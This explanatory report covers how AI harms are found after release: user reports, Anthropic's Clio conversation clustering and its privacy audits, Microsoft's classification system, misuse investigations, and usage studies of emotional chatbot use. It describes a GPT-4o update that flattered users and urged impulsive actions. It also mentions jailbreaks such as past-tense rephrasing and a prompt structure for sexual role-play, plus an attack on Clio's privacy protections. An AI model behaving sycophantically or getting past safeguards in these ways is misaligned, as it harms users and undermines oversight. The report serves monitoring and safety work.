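# Discovering unanticipated AI harms from deployment data and user reports

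## How harms are found after an AI system is released

Companies test AI systems before release, but the tests miss some harms. People discover these later through conversation logs, complaints, social media posts, news reports, lawsuits, or the records of hotlines, clinics and police. Many recent examples involve chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Clinicians have described a minority of users who develop delusions or enter a suicidal crisis over days or weeks of chatbot use. Methods for finding such harms are new. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found neither validated methods nor a common vocabulary.

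In this report, deployment data are records of how people use a released AI system, such as conversations, ratings and account activity. A signal is a report or pattern that suggests an unconfirmed harm. A harm category is a named type of harm that developers, researchers or regulators define, test for or track. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. A harm is unanticipated if the developer had no test or monitoring in place to catch it at release, even if someone had warned of it.

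Harm also differs from risk. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI, treats risk as the probability that something will go wrong and harm as a setback that has happened to someone. It counts serious fear and anxiety as setbacks too, so its definition of harm is broader than a court's or a hospital's would be.

### What tests before release leave out

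Much pre-release testing takes one of two forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that yields a score, and red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system behave badly to find its faults. Both can only test for issues that somebody thinks to look for, a limit described in *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind Claude. For example, researchers have got past a model's safety training simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense, which is easy to test for once someone has thought of it.

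A model can also score well on tests and still behave badly in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap". It cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

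Tests are also short. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers and researchers check chatbots for mental health risks. Early tests looked at a single reply, and newer ones tend to use five turns, each consisting of a message and its answer. Harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges. Long conversations can also affect the model's answers. In a 40-turn test published in October 2025 by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the company's August model gave fewer desirable answers as the conversation grew longer, while its October model held steadier. Even in a long conversation, someone can lose sleep, withdraw from friends and use a chatbot compulsively without receiving one reply that a tester would mark as wrong.

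Whether a reply does harm can depend on who reads it. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on wanted to know whether a system's users were children, doctors or the elderly, because the answer "changes the stakes". *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for testing AI systems by users' stage of life, gives the example of a jump in session length, which might mean healthy interest among adults and a one-sided emotional attachment among adolescents. A company that tracks only the average across all users would take the jump as a sign of popularity and could miss the harm to adolescents.

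Some of the people harmed by an AI system never use it. For example, a stranger might use an image generator to make a sexual picture of a woman without her consent. The developer's user tests don't include her, and she has no account through which to complain. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure, because the company has less reason to spend money on preventing harm to third parties.

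### Harms nobody foresaw and harms nobody monitored

The definition of an unanticipated harm covers harms that nobody had thought of, as well as dangers that people knew about but the company did not measure.

OpenAI has described a case in which it knew of a risk but did not measure it before release. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in that model for a while. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance, an attachment to a chatbot that displaces a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Neither the discussions nor the research had reached the release process,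 which had no evaluation tracking sycophancy. The standard tests looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version and the company compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. It began to roll the update back on April 28.

The A/B test could not have caught the problem, however many people took part, because it measured what users liked, and they liked the flattering model.

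Clear examples of harms that nobody foresaw are harder to find, since somebody has usually written a warning somewhere. Grief over the loss of an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, comes fairly close. Rowe and colleagues found posts about this grief when companies discontinued a companion or changed its personality. The category was missing from the MIT AI Risk Repository, the expert-made list of AI risks with which they compared their own, though absence from one list is weak evidence that nobody had thought of it. The ways people use AI also change. OpenAI wrote that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to an extent the company had not seen a year earlier.

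When a company already knows of a danger, it can write the missing test and give someone the authority to stop a launch over the result. To find harms that nobody anticipated, it needs a way to search without a fixed question, such as using software to group similar conversations or providing an open channel for reports. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company knew of a danger, because companies rarely publish what their staff discussed before a launch.

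### From an event to a harm category

Getting from one person's bad experience to a harm category takes several steps, usually carried out by different people. In an invented example, a company updates its chatbot to be more encouraging. Dan, who has diabetes, has planned his meals with the chatbot for three months. Its replies have praised longer and longer fasts, and one evening he faints.

1. Someone notices. Dan's sister finds him on the kitchen floor.
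2. Someone attributes the harm to the AI. The hospital blames missed meals. His sister scrolls back through the chat, reads the praise and blames the chatbot.
3. Someone reports it. She fills in the company's complaint form.
4. An analyst links cases. A member of staff finds eleven similar complaints, filed variously under dieting, running and religion, and sees that all of them involve fasting and very long conversations.
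5. Someone measures frequency. The company draws a random sample of 100,000 conversations and finds 30 in which the chatbot encouraged a person with an illness to fast.
6. A test or rule follows. The company writes a sixty-turn test with a simulated patient, and "encouragement of unsafe fasting" becomes something it checks before each release.

Harms are easily attributed to something other than the AI system because another explanation is nearly always available. Dan, for example, really had missed his meals. People may also doubt that what happened to them counts as harm until they hear from others. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which participants had this difficulty with the behaviour of algorithms. Reporting fails even more often than attribution. Many harmed users tell no one, and those who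 want to report a harm may not know where to do so. Even specialists at the workshops for Rao and colleagues were unsure where to report a problem with a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

Reports can also pile up without anybody linking them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. Academics who analysed the complaints together found troubling trends, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or law that had resulted from such patterns. They contrast this with VAERS, the US system for reports of health problems after vaccination, whose staff watch for unusually frequent events. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in individual patients, and later analysis of the VAERS reports helped show that the raised risk was confined to younger men. Dai and colleagues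 argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have shown this sooner.

Other industries have used reports of harm after release to guide testing before release. For example, reports to a US database of medical device failures showed some devices failing along racial lines. According to *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025), these findings informed official guidance on who should take part in trials before such devices reach the market.

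Real cases do not always follow this order. A company that studies its own traffic may measure a pattern before anyone complains. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days and afterwards began adding sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations.

### Kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence enters the sequence at a different point, which largely determines what it can prove.

| Evidence | Who sees the harm | Is the total number of users known? | Can it show cause? |
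|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of a company's own traffic | Company staff or software, as text | Yes, to the company | For the model's replies, by comparing versions; for the user's later life, rarely |
| Public and donated chat logs | Researchers | No | Seldom; a long log can show what came first |
| Ratings and complaints | The user or a relative | Yes, to the company, but not how many harmed users stayed silent | No |
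| Social media posts | The user, then strangers | No | No |
| News reports | Journalists and their sources | No | Seldom; a reporter can reconstruct single cases |
| Lawsuits and government investigations | Lawyers, courts, regulators | Sometimes, if the company must hand over records | The parties dispute it case by case |
| Hotlines, clinics and police | Staff who deal with the person | Only their own caseload | Sometimes plausible for one person, after a full history |

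Most of these sources yield case reports, which show how many people reported a harm but not how many used the system. Dan's company has twelve complaints. If 200,000 people discuss diets with the chatbot, that is 60 complaints per million users; if 20 million do, it is 0.6. Nobody outside the company can tell which rate is right, and neither includes the people who fainted but never complained.

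Public databases of AI incidents have the same weakness on a larger scale. The AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit cases, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to turn such counts into rates by dividing them by some measure of use. For driverless cars it uses the miles that companies report to California, which is a sensible measure. For deepfakes (realistic faked images or recordings of people) it uses, for lack of a better measure, the number of programmers who have bookmarked the relevant software on the code-sharing site GitHub. The method also corrects for reports that arrive days or months late, and uses Google search trends to separate a rise in danger from a rise in public attention.

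Some distortions in incident counts would remain even if the counts were converted to rates. Counts in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 failures by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), depend on who publishes. A single research site supplied the largest block of records, and companies with well-developed disclosure programmes appear more often. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' own risk disclosures, notes that databases built on press coverage over-represent large English-speaking firms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children but includes no child's own account. It probably undercounts dependency and other slow harms, because they seldom produce a single event that a newspaper or court would record.

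Traffic samples, by contrast, show how common a kind of conversation is but not what happened to the user afterward. Thirty conversations in 100,000 is 0.03%, but the log stops when the user closes the app, so the company cannot tell whether any of those thirty people fasted, let alone fainted. Morrin and colleagues, several of them psychiatrists, add that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. The patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least, while others whose talk is wild and disordered may be in no danger. To protect privacy, the Anthropic system that Tamkin and colleagues describe also discards any group of conversations that comes from too few accounts, and a rare harm may be in one of those groups.

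Linking the two kinds of evidence would help more than collecting more of either. Morrin and colleagues want clinicians to report suspected cases, invite patients to donate their chat transcripts, and, with consent, link those transcripts to hospital admissions, medication changes and episodes of self-harm. Researchers could then match conversations to outcomes. To calculate the rate of harm, they would still need the number of people exposed, which the companies hold.

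### The comparison with drug safety

The idea of a signal comes from drug regulators, who have long worked with incomplete reports. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) screens the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects. Its *What is a signal?* describes a signal as essentially a hypothesis, usually based on more than one report, that justifies a closer look but doesn't establish that the medicine caused the effect. Specialists then assess causality, and national regulators may change the patient leaflet, issue a warning or withdraw the drug. The FDA, the US regulator, warns that the reports it receives are unverified, sometimes duplicated, and can't be used to calculate how often a side effect occurs. Even so, reporting helps investigators decide where to look. Several proposals would set up similar reporting for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025)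 recommends government-run reporting of adverse events. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests extending the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which the public and health workers report side effects, to mental health harms from chatbots.

The comparison with drugs fails in two ways. First, *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) points out that a drug has a stable chemical composition, whereas an AI system changes and depends heavily on its setting. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and the sycophantic version lasted only days. A complaint that arrives a month later may concern a model that no user can reach any more, and an analyst who pools a year of reports is combining data on several different products. Second, a chatbot has no prescriber. A doctor knows who received a drug, at what dose and for what condition, and can include this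 in a report. Dan decided for himself how much to use the chatbot, and the only record of his use is a chat log on his phone and the company's servers.

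## Grouping private conversations by machine to find patterns

A chatbot company's servers hold the fullest record of how people use its product, but users send millions of messages a day, too many for staff to read. Many of the messages are about health, money or other private matters, and some would distress reviewers. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio ("Claude insights and observations"), since renamed Anthropic Insights. Its AI models read the conversations, and most employees see only descriptions of large groups of them. Tamkin and colleagues published the system's prompts and most of its settings, so outsiders can study, copy and test the design.

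### From a message to a cluster

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations, and Anthropic's sampling method affects which harms it can find. If Anthropic samples whole conversations, a 300-message exchange is as likely to be selected as a single question. If it samples individual replies and then collects the conversations around them, long conversations come up more often, which helps when looking for the slow spirals that clinicians describe. Anthropic has used both methods. Staff can also narrow the sample by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics.

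Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the next steps with messages from WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. In one message, a player of Jailbreak, a Roblox game, asks why their crew would want to play ranked three-against-three matches when the top crews are online, but doesn't want the usual answer about improving skills.

Clio first extracts attributes, called facets, from the conversation. A program can count some of these, such as the number of turns. For others, a small, cheap Claude model reads the conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user's overall request is. The answer must be at most two sentences long and leave out names, places and other identifying details. For the Roblox player, the model wrote that the user wanted reasons why their crew in the game Jailbreak might play ranked matches against top crews, beyond generic skill improvement.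 It named the game even though the published prompt forbids proper nouns.

Another model then turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Each of Clio's embeddings has 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map. The model has learned from a very large set of examples to place texts closer together the more similar their meanings are. "Plan a three-day fast" should end up close to "go without food until Thursday", although the two have no words in common.

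With two numbers instead of 768, the calculation fits on paper. In this invented example, the first number is high for texts about food and the second for texts about programming. (The numbers in a real embedding have no such tidy meanings.)

| Conversation | Summary | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Plan meals around a long fast | (8, 1) |
| B | Ease hunger during a religious fast | (9, 2) |
| C | Cook lentils for a week of lunches | (7, 3) |
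| D | Fix a loop in a program | (1, 8) |
| E | Explain a database error | (2, 9) |
| F | Write the code for a recipe website | (3, 7) |

A method called k-means sorts the points into a chosen number of groups, k. Each group's centre is the average of its members' coordinates. The computer picks k starting centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, recalculates the centres, and repeats the last two steps until no point changes group.

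Suppose k is 2 and the computer happens to start with two food conversations, A and C, as the centres. B is nearer to A. The three programming conversations are far from both but slightly nearer to C, so the first round groups them with C. The new centres are (8.5, 1.5) for A and B, and (3.25, 6.75) for the other four. C is now 2.1 units from the first centre and 5.3 from the second, so it moves to the food group. The centres shift to (8, 2) and (2, 8), no other conversation changes group, and the computer stops.

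Real runs can produce thousands of clusters. Tamkin and colleagues keep their values of k secret because abusers could use them to estimate how much traffic they could generate before it formed its own cluster.

A larger Claude model names each cluster. It receives 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so it can tell what sets the group apart, and writes a two-sentence description and a short title. The Roblox conversation was in the cluster titled "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings". Thousands of titles are too many to browse, so the model also sorts the clusters into broader groups, and sorts those again. The gaming cluster went into "Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies" and then into "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment", from which a reader can learn almost nothing about the player's question.

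An analyst can browse the result as a tree or as a map on which similar clusters lie near each other. They might colour the map by language or by the share of requests Claude refused, then open a broad group such as writing and find a smaller cluster of formulaic text for search engines. Most employees can see only the clusters' titles, descriptions and counts.

The whole process is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that it costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, including $45 for the first reading. They assume fairly short conversations, so months of chat with an AI companion would cost more to process.

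Clustering requires less foresight than a test, but someone still has to choose a question, which determines how the conversations are grouped. In Dan's invented case, complaints about fasting were split among dieting, running and religion. Clustering the conversations by what users asked for would probably split them the same way. To group them together, an analyst would have to ask about the chatbot's conduct, such as whether it encouraged people to ignore physical symptoms, and would need a reason to think of that question.

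### How well the clusters match the conversations

To test the whole process, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations, which covered 18 topics such as illegal drug manufacture and dangerous home medical procedures. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness about such subjects explains part of the drop, since it affected both the test conversations and the sorting. Some topics also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

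Both figures come from a test that was easier than real discovery, because the researchers gave Clio the list of correct topics and it only had to sort its own small clusters into them. The test shows that Clio can recognise known topics, but not that it would find an unlisted one. When the researchers ran it without the list, the groups looked sensible, though some were too broad. For example, many questions about geopolitics ended up in a cluster about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

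Staff also checked 200 real conversations by hand, half of which Anthropic's safety software had flagged. The summaries were accurate in 96% of cases. Most of the errors came in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. In a separate check, about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there. The clusters seem dependable for broad questions. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), an Anthropic study, found that clusters and individually labelled conversations gave similar results for how much different occupations use AI.

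These checks mostly concern topics, but many harms lie in how a chatbot behaves or how its user feels. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the company did not validate questions about model behaviour or users' emotions in the original study, so that study's accuracy figures do not support clusters based on those questions.

### Four layers of privacy protection

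Clio has four safeguards that are meant to keep private details away from analysts:

1. The model that summarises a conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
2. Clio drops any cluster that comes from too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. The model that names the clusters also has instructions to leave out private information.
4. Another model reads the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private details.

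In an audit of 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and the audit found no private information in the final cluster descriptions. The auditor was also an AI model. Tamkin and colleagues had tested it on 1,237 examples, and it judged 98% of them correctly.

Outsiders have since tried to get around these protections. In 2026 Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from published clusters, and the team could not. But in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz recovered private medical details from a copy of Clio that they ran on invented patient chats. They dispute that the Imperial audit rules out such an attack. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. A research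 system, *Urania* (2025), instead offers a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

### What Anthropic has found with Clio

For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off Clio's minimum cluster size and final audit so that a few authorised staff can trace a cluster to the accounts behind it. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large cluster, found in September 2024, in which a network of automated accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Clio also found a network that used one elaborate prompt structure to get Claude to engage in sexual role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Software that looks for matching text would have missed some of these schemes, which Clio caught because it compares meanings.

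Anthropic also runs Clio when it expects surprises. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop, and it clustered a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so. Staff used the results to refine their safeguards and act against some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues name no specific harm that earlier tests had missed, so the case is better evidence of how a company might search for unanticipated harms than of success in finding one.

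The results before the November 2024 US election were similar. Many political clusters were ordinary, such as explanations of the US political system. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed involved general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already banned.

Anthropic repeated the exercise two years later with a sample of 250,000 conversations from a single week. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and that requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002%. In a sample of that size, that would be roughly five conversations, which are unlikely to form a cluster, so a company would normally find them only by searching for them specifically.

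Clio has been more clearly useful for finding faults in other safety tools. Anthropic already used classifiers, models that label a message or conversation, to flag violations of its rules. The researchers had a Claude model rate how concerning each of 500,000 sampled conversations was, from 1 to 5. They compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship.

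The clusters where the two measures disagreed pointed to mistakes. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged job seekers' résumés, probably because résumés are full of personal information and the rules forbid using Claude to track people. Other false alarms included ordinary questions about computer security and combat statistics for monsters in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

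This comparison treats the concern rating as the right answer. The rating agreed well with human judgement on the 200 conversations that staff checked by hand, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But if the rating model and the classifiers both miss the same harm, there will be no disagreement to investigate. For example, both might treat steady praise for an unusual diet as harmless.

### What clustering misses and what it exaggerates

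Clio finds patterns that recur across many conversations, so it is poorly suited to spotting a single case of extreme misuse. It also cannot determine what a user intends. If someone splits a harmful project between several chatbots, each company may see only innocent-looking pieces. Like any sample of conversations, Clio's clusters leave out what people do after the chat.

A harm can be present even if no cluster shows it, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. The summaries may have left it out, users may have disguised it, or k-means may have scattered the cases among other topics. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on its consumer app cover several topics. If a student mentions suicidal thoughts halfway through an hour of algebra, the conversation may be grouped with homework help.

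Clustering can also make problems look worse than they are. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes how a poorly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind a cluster. The groups had tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there failed on conversations with Claude, which are less casual.

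Questions about faults are especially risky because a model asked to critique the chatbot's conduct in every conversation will produce a critique even when the conduct was fine. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to cluster only conversations that a separate classifier has flagged.

The cluster titles can add to the exaggeration. The naming prompts favour clear descriptions of harm, and Claude tends to find fault when asked to describe problems. A title may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", or agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". This is tolerable in a search for signals, where a false alarm may do less harm than a miss, but it makes the clusters unsuitable for counting. Two runs on the same conversations also produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how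 common something is, and clusters for understanding what each category contains.

### Microsoft's set categories and open copies of Clio

Microsoft researchers built a system around set categories for Copilot in Bing, a chatbot in the company's search engine. Microsoft Research's *Semantic Telemetry* describes how a language model summarises some conversations, drafts a list of categories with definitions, and revises the list as it works through further batches. A model then uses the finished list to label new conversations. The researchers applied this to five million anonymised chats from August and September 2024 to study their topics and the difficulty of the tasks.

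A stable list lets analysts track a category's growth from month to month, which is hard when every run produces new clusters. But the system may file an unfamiliar kind of conversation under the nearest existing label until someone revises the list. Microsoft has described using the system to track topics, users' expertise and their satisfaction, so there is little evidence of how well it would find harms.

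Microsoft's system also works on a much larger scale, processing hundreds of millions of sampled conversations a week, according to Microsoft Research's *Technical approach for classifying human-AI interactions at scale*. At that volume engineers look for ways to save money, some of which reduce accuracy. When a model classified ten conversations at once, 15–20% of the topic labels changed between repeated runs of the same prompt. Cutting long conversations short also saves money but can remove the most important part, which is a serious flaw in any search for harms that develop over hundreds of exchanges. Switching to a newer model can also change the labels, so an apparent rise in a topic might come from the new model rather than from a change in what users do.

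Programmers outside the companies have rebuilt Clio from its published description. *Kura* is one open-source version. *Local LLM Version of Anthropic's Hierarchical Conversation Clusterer* (Phylliida, 2025) presents another, which uses models on a person's own computer and was run on about 400,000 conversations. Researchers can use these tools to search public or donated chat logs, and can read the conversations in a cluster to check whether its title describes them accurately. They still have no access to the companies' own traffic.

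### Reports from threat investigators

AI companies also publish reports on misuse that human investigators have traced. An investigator starts from a lead, such as a suspicious account or post, and can follow it beyond the chatbot. In one case, OpenAI's staff investigated AI-written social media posts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that they found a website of copied and misattributed academic work, an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia, and efforts to hide the operators' Russian origins. Chat logs alone would probably not have revealed all of this.

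Many of the schemes in these reports are old ones that now use AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance systems for monitoring dissidents and a network of fake dating apps. It also describes hackers moving from using AI as an assistant to using it as an "orchestrator". OpenAI's cases include an operation in Cambodia that, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, ran romance, investment and fake police scams.

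Influence operators have also found new subjects and disguises. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably from China, that generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) uses the term "false front" for operations that hide behind invented journalists or research bodies. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that one fake research centre recruited real people in Latin America, who appear not to have known that Russians ran it.

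Illicit distillation, in which a company copies the abilities of a rival's model into its own without permission, is a kind of misuse more specific to AI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert, industrial-scale campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic objects that developers have released the copies without safeguards to match their abilities, for example in biology and cybersecurity. It also has a commercial reason to object, since the copies can compete with its products.

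Investigators can often establish who was behind a set of accounts and what else those people did, which a cluster title doesn't show. The two methods work well together. In the case of the search-engine spam network, Clio produced the cluster and staff then examined the accounts. But published cases don't show how common misuse is, because companies choose which ones to publish. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel activity, not typical misuse.

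Threat investigators also look for people who mean to do wrong. Anthropic's report covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation. Someone like Dan, who asks for ordinary advice and is harmed by following it, breaks no rule, so investigators have no reason to open a case.

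## What large usage studies found that developers had not expected

Someone like Dan does turn up in a usage study. For these studies, a company samples all its conversations, not only suspicious ones, and has a model sort them by topic or tone. OpenAI was slow to study distress this way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that in early 2025 the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. Studies by OpenAI and Anthropic have since found that a small share of conversations are emotional and that a few heavy users account for many of them. Users also tend to approve of some of the conversations that worry researchers most.

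### How much chatbot use is personal

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had a model classify a representative sample of messages to the consumer version of ChatGPT. The sample contained 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study. The model labelled one message at a time but could read the ten before it, since some people keep everything in one long conversation that jumps between topics.

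By mid-2025 more than 70% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. But few messages concerned feelings. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role play 0.4%, according to a summary by United Nations University. OpenAI's researchers called the 1.9% "fairly small", The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports. OpenAI also classed 11% of use as "expressing", a broader category of messages that neither ask for information nor request a task and usually involve reflection, exploration or play.

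In February 2026, OpenAI released data from 100,000 conversations in which the share of work messages fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI has since extended the series to September 2026, but the data exclude business accounts and its coding tool, Codex. Some of the apparent shift towards personal use may therefore come from people moving their work to products the data don't cover.

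Anthropic found a similarly small share for Claude in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). The researchers used Clio to search about 4.5 million conversations for "affective" ones, in which people turn to Claude for emotional or psychological needs such as relationship advice, counselling, companionship or romantic role play. They excluded requests to write stories and role play with fewer than four user messages, which left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9%. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5%, and romantic or sexual role play less than 0.1%.

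Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a higher figure. In about 6% of a random sample of 1 million conversations, people wanted a view on what to do next, such as whether to take a job or move across the world. The two studies define their categories differently, so the figures don't show that emotional use doubled.

Other sources make companionship look far more common. A ranking of AI uses by the writer Marc Zao-Sanders put therapy and companionship first. Belshaw points out in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* that the ranking drew mainly on Reddit forums and had no stated methodology. People are more likely to post about falling in love with a chatbot than about having it fix an email. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reveals How (and Which) People Are Using ChatGPT* also cites surveys in which about one in three teenagers used chatbots for social interaction and about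 half of adult users had used them for psychological support.

The surveys and the usage studies can both be right, because surveys count people and OpenAI counted messages. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 messages each in a week, and 1.9% of the messages concern relationships and feelings. Those 1,900 messages could come from 19 people who talk about nothing else (1.9% of users) or from 950 people who send two each (95%). A company can't distinguish these cases from the message share alone. ChatGPT's users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day, so even 1.9% is around 48 million a day.

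Products differ too. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic role play, bans sexually explicit content and admits only adults, so its figure of under 0.1% is a poor guide to how people use an app that sells virtual girlfriends. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with general ones such as ChatGPT.

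Anthropic's 2025 study also contained some weak reassurance. Users' language became slightly more positive between the first three and last three messages of supportive conversations. People often open with their problem, which would produce some of that effect by itself. A person may well also sound happier as a delusion grows. The study did not examine delusions or extreme use, and it looked at conversations separately, so it provided little evidence about dependency. It did find that some long counselling or coaching conversations turned into companionship, although the user had not come for that.

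### Heavy users and the trial with MIT

Advanced Voice Mode led OpenAI to study its users' emotional attachment for the first time. The company introduced this version of ChatGPT, which sighed and paused for breath, in May 2024, and some outside testers told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended. One researcher described the project to Hill and Valentino-DeVries as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find".

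In the first of two parts of *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 classifiers for signs of emotional use, such as loneliness, requests for support or a chatbot calling the user "honey". They ran these on more than 3 million conversations without reading the conversations themselves. They counted anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users of Advanced Voice Mode on any day as a heavy user, and compared heavy users with randomly chosen users of the same feature.

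Even among heavy users, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Only the most emotional tenth showed the signs regularly, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations. A platform-wide average would have hidden this group.

The researchers also received 4,076 survey responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Heavy users answered much like the other respondents, though they were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset when its voice or personality changed. The survey may have missed the people of most interest, because it included only those who chose to answer a pop-up on the website, and the voice feature had started out on phones.

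In ordinary use, voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations. A humanlike voice may make people more emotional, or people who want company may be more likely to choose voice. To separate these explanations, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial that randomly assigned participants to use voice or text.

The researchers recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. They randomly gave each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three tasks (a daily personal topic, a daily impersonal topic or a free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

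| What differed between participants | What decided it | What Fang and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Text or voice | Chance | Slightly less loneliness and dependence with voice, at equal time spent |
| Personal topics or free choice | Chance | Slightly more loneliness but less dependence with personal topics, at equal time spent |
| Minutes per day | The participant | More time went with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less socialising |
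| Earlier use of companion apps | The participant's past | Earlier use went with more dependence and problematic use |

The effects of voice were small. People who used the engaging voice ended about 0.1 points lower on a five-point scale of dependence than those who used text. Participants who typed also had more emotional conversations than those who used voice, whereas in ordinary use voice conversations were more emotional. This suggests that people who wanted an emotional exchange had been choosing voice, rather than that voice had been making conversations more emotional.

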